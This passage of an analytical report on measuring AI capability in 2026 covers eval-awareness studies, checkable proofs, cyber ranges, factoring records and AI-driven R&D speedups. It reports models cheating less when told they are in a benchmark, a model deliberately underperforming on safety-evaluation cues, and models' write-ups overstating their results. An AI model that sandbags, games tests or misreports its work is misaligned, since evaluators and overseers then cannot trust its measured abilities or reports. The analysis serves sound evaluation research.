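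Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the rate in opposite directions. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, so they were not behaving better for the tests.

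A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable models is consistent with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task on which they tended to cheat, then added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line told the models both that they were being tested and what the test was for, so we can't tell which caused the drop. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single task.

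Although both studies measured conduct rather than ability, they suggest a problem for inability arguments. Testers can sometimes disguise a test of honesty as ordinary work, but a test that asks for a series of cyberattacks is harder to disguise, and a model with a reason to hide that ability would know when to hide it. Training on correct examples, however, may work even when the model recognises the test. Jang and colleagues' programming model held back when it saw a sign that its task came from a safety evaluation, and the training restored its performance with that sign still in view.

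## Proofs, break-ins and faster research as evidence of what AI can do

Although a model can fail a test on purpose, it can't get a wrong proof past a program that checks every step. In 2026, AI systems settled open problems in mathematics, broke into a hardened test network, helped factor record-sized numbers and seem to have sped up the research that produces their successors. Each result puts a lower bound on the capability of whatever produced it, which may be a model, ten thousand copies of a model, or a company with a model and a great many computers.

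### A proof that anyone can check

*3-SAT* is the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list. Each condition specifies an answer for at most three of the choices, and it holds if at least one of those choices matches. Checking a combination takes one pass through the list, but finding one that works is much harder, because *n* choices allow 2ⁿ combinations. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online collection of open problems, gives the record as of August 2026 as a method whose running time grows like 1.307ⁿ, which means that every 100 extra choices multiply the time by about 400 billion.

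The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* limited such improvements. Under it, the time in the worst cases must grow at least as fast as *c*ⁿ for some fixed *c* above 1. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The exponent in the new running time grows more slowly than *n*. If the running time were 2^√*n*, which is not the actual formula, going from 10,000 choices to 10,100 would multiply the time by 1.4.

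Only a proof could have established this for puzzles of every size, because a program that is fast on every puzzle tried so far may slow down on larger ones. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof came with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. An evaluator who could never have found the proof and can't follow it can still run the check. The system that produced the proof can do at least that much, even if it was lucky or wasn't trying its hardest.

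Lean checks only the theorem it is given, though. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) warns that such proofs are very sensitive to how people formulate the statement, and that experts often have to check the formulation. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is an example. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that the published result is narrower than the announcement. It concerns a smooth fluid that starts at rest and develops a singularity, which is a point where the speed becomes infinite, according to Scientific American. A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the theorem must involve an outside force. Exactly what OpenAI proved therefore depends on which forces the statement allows.

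The lower bound also belongs to the whole system that did the work. According to The Next Web, about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, which adds up to a century of agent time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that they ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Someone with one copy of a public model can't conclude that it would do the same. (GPT-6 Astra did handle the Lean version, in a further 17 hours.)

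It is harder to judge how far above human ability such a proof puts the system. People usually measure an open problem's difficulty by how long experts have failed to solve it, but the experts may have failed because they expected the wrong answer. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture. The same may be true of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results assumed.

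Luck seems a poor explanation for the refutation, at least. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says an internal Claude model found the core of a separate refutation on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its own.

### Weaknesses that outsiders can't examine

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says the discoveries came from tests of unreleased models and pose no immediate threat to the public. It does not name any algorithms or describe any methods.

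Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks in detail. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other works against a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Cryptography Engineering points out that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can watch it recover keys and sign messages of their choosing. The AES attack speeds up a computation that would still take too long to run, so people can verify it only by checking the argument that it works.

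The word "weakness" covers flaws of very different severity. Suppose an attack cuts the work of breaking a cipher from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹²⁰. That is 256 times faster and would impress cryptographers, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 42 billion years to finish. Outsiders can't tell from the December statement how severe the weaknesses it reports are.

They do have some indirect evidence. The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by the US government, confirmed that the discovery is new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. Both companies also moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027, and an expensive change of plan is better evidence than an announcement. It is reasonable to believe the weaknesses exist, but the belief rests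 on testimony, which a Lean proof makes unnecessary.

The companies could prove more without publishing their methods. An outside cryptographer could generate new keys and ask the companies to forge signatures for them. This test would work only if the attack were practical, and it would reveal which scheme was weak, which may be what the companies most want to hide.

### A network that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke

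AISI also tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range based on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate weak path for the model to find.

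OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Nobody helped them during the runs. The results therefore show what the models can do under these conditions. They don't cover public use or a company with an alert security team.

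The bound is good under those conditions. The rule of three has an exact form for short runs, which puts the 95% lower limit on the success rate at 0.05^(1/12), or 78%, after 12 successes in 12 independent attempts. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 attempts, the limit is 76%, and it would be 66% if the interrupted run counted as a failure. Outsiders can read AISI's technical report, but they would need the range to check the result. AISI has a good reason not to publish the range, since later models could then learn it in training.

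Sol's failures were much weaker evidence about the models that came after it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the range, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." An attack on a network is a long chain of steps, and a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. The table assumes 30 steps, each of which must succeed on the first try.

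| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack | Chance of 12 failures in 12 runs | Chance of 12 successes in 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 59% | about 0 |
| 95% | 21% | 6% | about 0 |
| 99% | 74% | about 0 | 3% |
| 99.9% | 97% | about 0 | 70% |

A model that gets nine out of ten steps right will probably fail all 12 runs, and would then score zero, the same as a model that gets almost every step wrong. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attackers can retry a step. But an evaluator who records how far each failed run got could tell the two models apart, and would have some warning about what the next model might do.

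Both Astra models succeeded on every Zero Energy attempt, so their success rate can't go any higher, but they still differ in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median success took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

### Who made the discovery?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic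 suggested. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them.

Biologists can check the DNA to see whether the enzyme system is there, but that won't tell them where the idea for the search came from, and the bound on Claude's capability depends on this. If the agents chose where to look, they can do something that few biologists can. If a person told them which kind of gene to look for and how to recognise a good candidate, the result shows only that they can carry out a large search quickly, which is useful but less surprising.

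A hint can save a great deal of work. Suppose a problem has 1,000 plausible lines of attack, only one of which works, and each takes an agent 100 hours to explore. Trying them all would take 100,000 hours. If somebody who knows the field narrows the list to ten, the agents need 1,000 hours, and the final result looks the same. The dispute over Navier–Stokes therefore matters for judging the model as well as for assigning credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied it. The Lean proof can't settle the dispute, because it would be equally valid either way.

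Sometimes an AI's supposed discovery is already in the published literature. Live in the Future recounts how an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions that other people had already published. The model had shown a real ability to search the literature, but not the announced ability to solve open problems.

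An RSA challenge number is the product of two large primes, and anyone can check a claimed factorization by multiplying. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that two factorizations in September broke the public record, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, then ran it on idle machines.

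Factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, by the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the best published method for numbers this size. Somebody with enough machines could have done that without a new idea, so the result doesn't suggest any new insight into factoring. It does show that Claude can adapt complicated mathematical software well enough for the computation to finish correctly. The factorization gives a firm lower bound on the combined capability of Weis, Claude, the old software and the idle processors. Measuring Claude's share would require knowing how long Weis would have needed on the same machines without it.

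### Counting the failures

Companies announce their successes but usually don't report failed attempts. If each try has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The rule of three, rearranged, gives about 3/*p* tries for a 95% chance of at least one success.

| Chance of success per try | Tries for an even chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
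| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 |

A laboratory that set its model 3,000 open problems would thus probably have a solution to announce even if the model could solve only one in a thousand. The solution would still be correct, but readers would be wrong to expect the model to solve the next problem too.

Repeated tries at a single problem are less misleading if answers are easy to check. Lean can reject 2,999 bad proofs and keep the good one, so a thousand copies of a model plus Lean can solve the problem, though this takes more compute than a single try. When answers are hard to check, somebody has to find the good one among the bad ones, and the bound on capability then partly reflects that person's ability. In Scientific American's account of the Erdős result, experts said that the proof would have been less convincing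 if people hadn't cleaned up the AI's work.

The remedy is to fix the list of problems in advance. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians had set from their own research. Readers can then compare the successes with the failures. Ten problems is a small sample, and they need expert review, but knowing the number attempted is still an improvement. Public records of progress usually omit it. For example, 4o4-ai, summarising a post about a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, notes that the contest's history lists only ideas that worked, which leaves out the failures of both people and agents.

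### Faster progress at Anthropic

How much an AI speeds up research can also be evidence of its capability. Observers don't need to attribute any particular discovery to the AI, but they do need to work out how fast the research would have gone without it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. METR, the group behind the time horizons, took no payment and sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises what they examined: benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, records of AI use and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but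 wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The public evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. The results depend heavily on which models are compared. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, with a sudden jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a smaller acceleration.

| Comparison | Pace, relative to the earlier trend |
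|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's version, after the jump | 1.63 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the public models alone would fit a single jump with no change of pace afterwards, but that the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, rule this out.

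Combined trends can also mislead because total growth can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI companies' total revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company with revenue of 90 grows 3.5-fold every year, and another with revenue of 10 grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The figures for Anthropic alone avoid this problem.

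Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not have ended the argument. Readers can check the arithmetic on the index but have to rely on METR's account of the rest.

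The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace, if AI is plausibly the cause. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup as "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. The index's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the speedup is above or below 2. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from mid-July's models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

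### From a doubled pace to the work of the models

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guesses AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to work out what doubling the pace of progress would require, treating capability as the product of training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. If methods used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

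Better methods in turn need both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so a two- to threefold speedup needs four to nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's very uncertain estimate is a factor of about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report for themselves. However, METR (2026) had guessed in a July note that speeding up researchers by a factor of about 3.5 would be enough to double the overall pace. The same doubling could therefore reflect very different contributions from the models.

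Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, has a rival explanation. A company whose researchers get through more experiments has a strong incentive to buy more computers to run them. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If both inputs triple, progress triples too, and the computers account for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. He argues from Anthropic's incentives, but the growth in its research compute would be better evidence. The dispute is also partly about whether to credit AI for the added computers. If Anthropic bought them because AI had given its researchers more to test, AI caused the purchase, but a company without the money would have gained much less from the same AI. Two causes that arrive together are hard to separate by their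 effects, as with the U-boat losses.

### A steeper loss curve

In November, OpenAI published a different measure of progress, called *pretraining loss*. A language model gives a probability to every fragment of text that might come next, and its pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Metaculus uses the same kind of score to compare forecasters. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

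Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, then at the newer pace each year's model gives the correct next fragment of text about 17% more probability than the previous year's did, compared with 2% at the older pace. Over a passage of 100 fragments, a 17% gain per fragment compounds to a factor of about six million.

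The loss bounds how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and it can reveal little about the finished system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An observer who had taken the flat curve as an upper bound on progress would have missed nearly everything that OpenAI's models learned to do in those years. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 respectively. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds Anthropic's own loss curve and also stresses that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

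The reverse inference, from a steep curve to a leap in ability, is also uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports that two capability indexes show no break matching the one in the loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output when working on a problem.

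The steeper curve also doesn't show that AI caused the improvement. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. That would produce a sharp bend in early 2026 without any help from AI. There may also be smaller distortions, because OpenAI changed the way it cuts text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Outsiders can't rerun the test to find out, because the sample comes from OpenAI's private code.

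### A training method the models didn't find

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether a model can invent a good training method by itself, as one might expect if AI really accounts for most of a doubled pace of research. Epoch AI chose a recent method, invented by people, that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to find something as good. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had found, so an evaluator who relied on the write-ups would have set the lower bound on the models' capability too high.

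This doesn't contradict METR's assessment. A model can speed up researchers by writing code, running experiments and finding mistakes while people still choose what to try, much as Claude helped Weis without inventing a new way to factor. METR was also assessing Anthropic's internal use of AI, which included unreleased models and far larger budgets. But the test does weigh against the simplest explanation of the speedup, that models already do the inventing.

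The result is a weak upper bound, for the reasons that apply to any failure. It covers one method, two models and a limited budget, and Sol also never broke into Zero Energy, though its successor did in every completed run. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task without fully solving it, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores reflect both invention and memory. Testing them fairly would require an unpublished method, and many of those belong to the companies whose models Epoch AI is testing.
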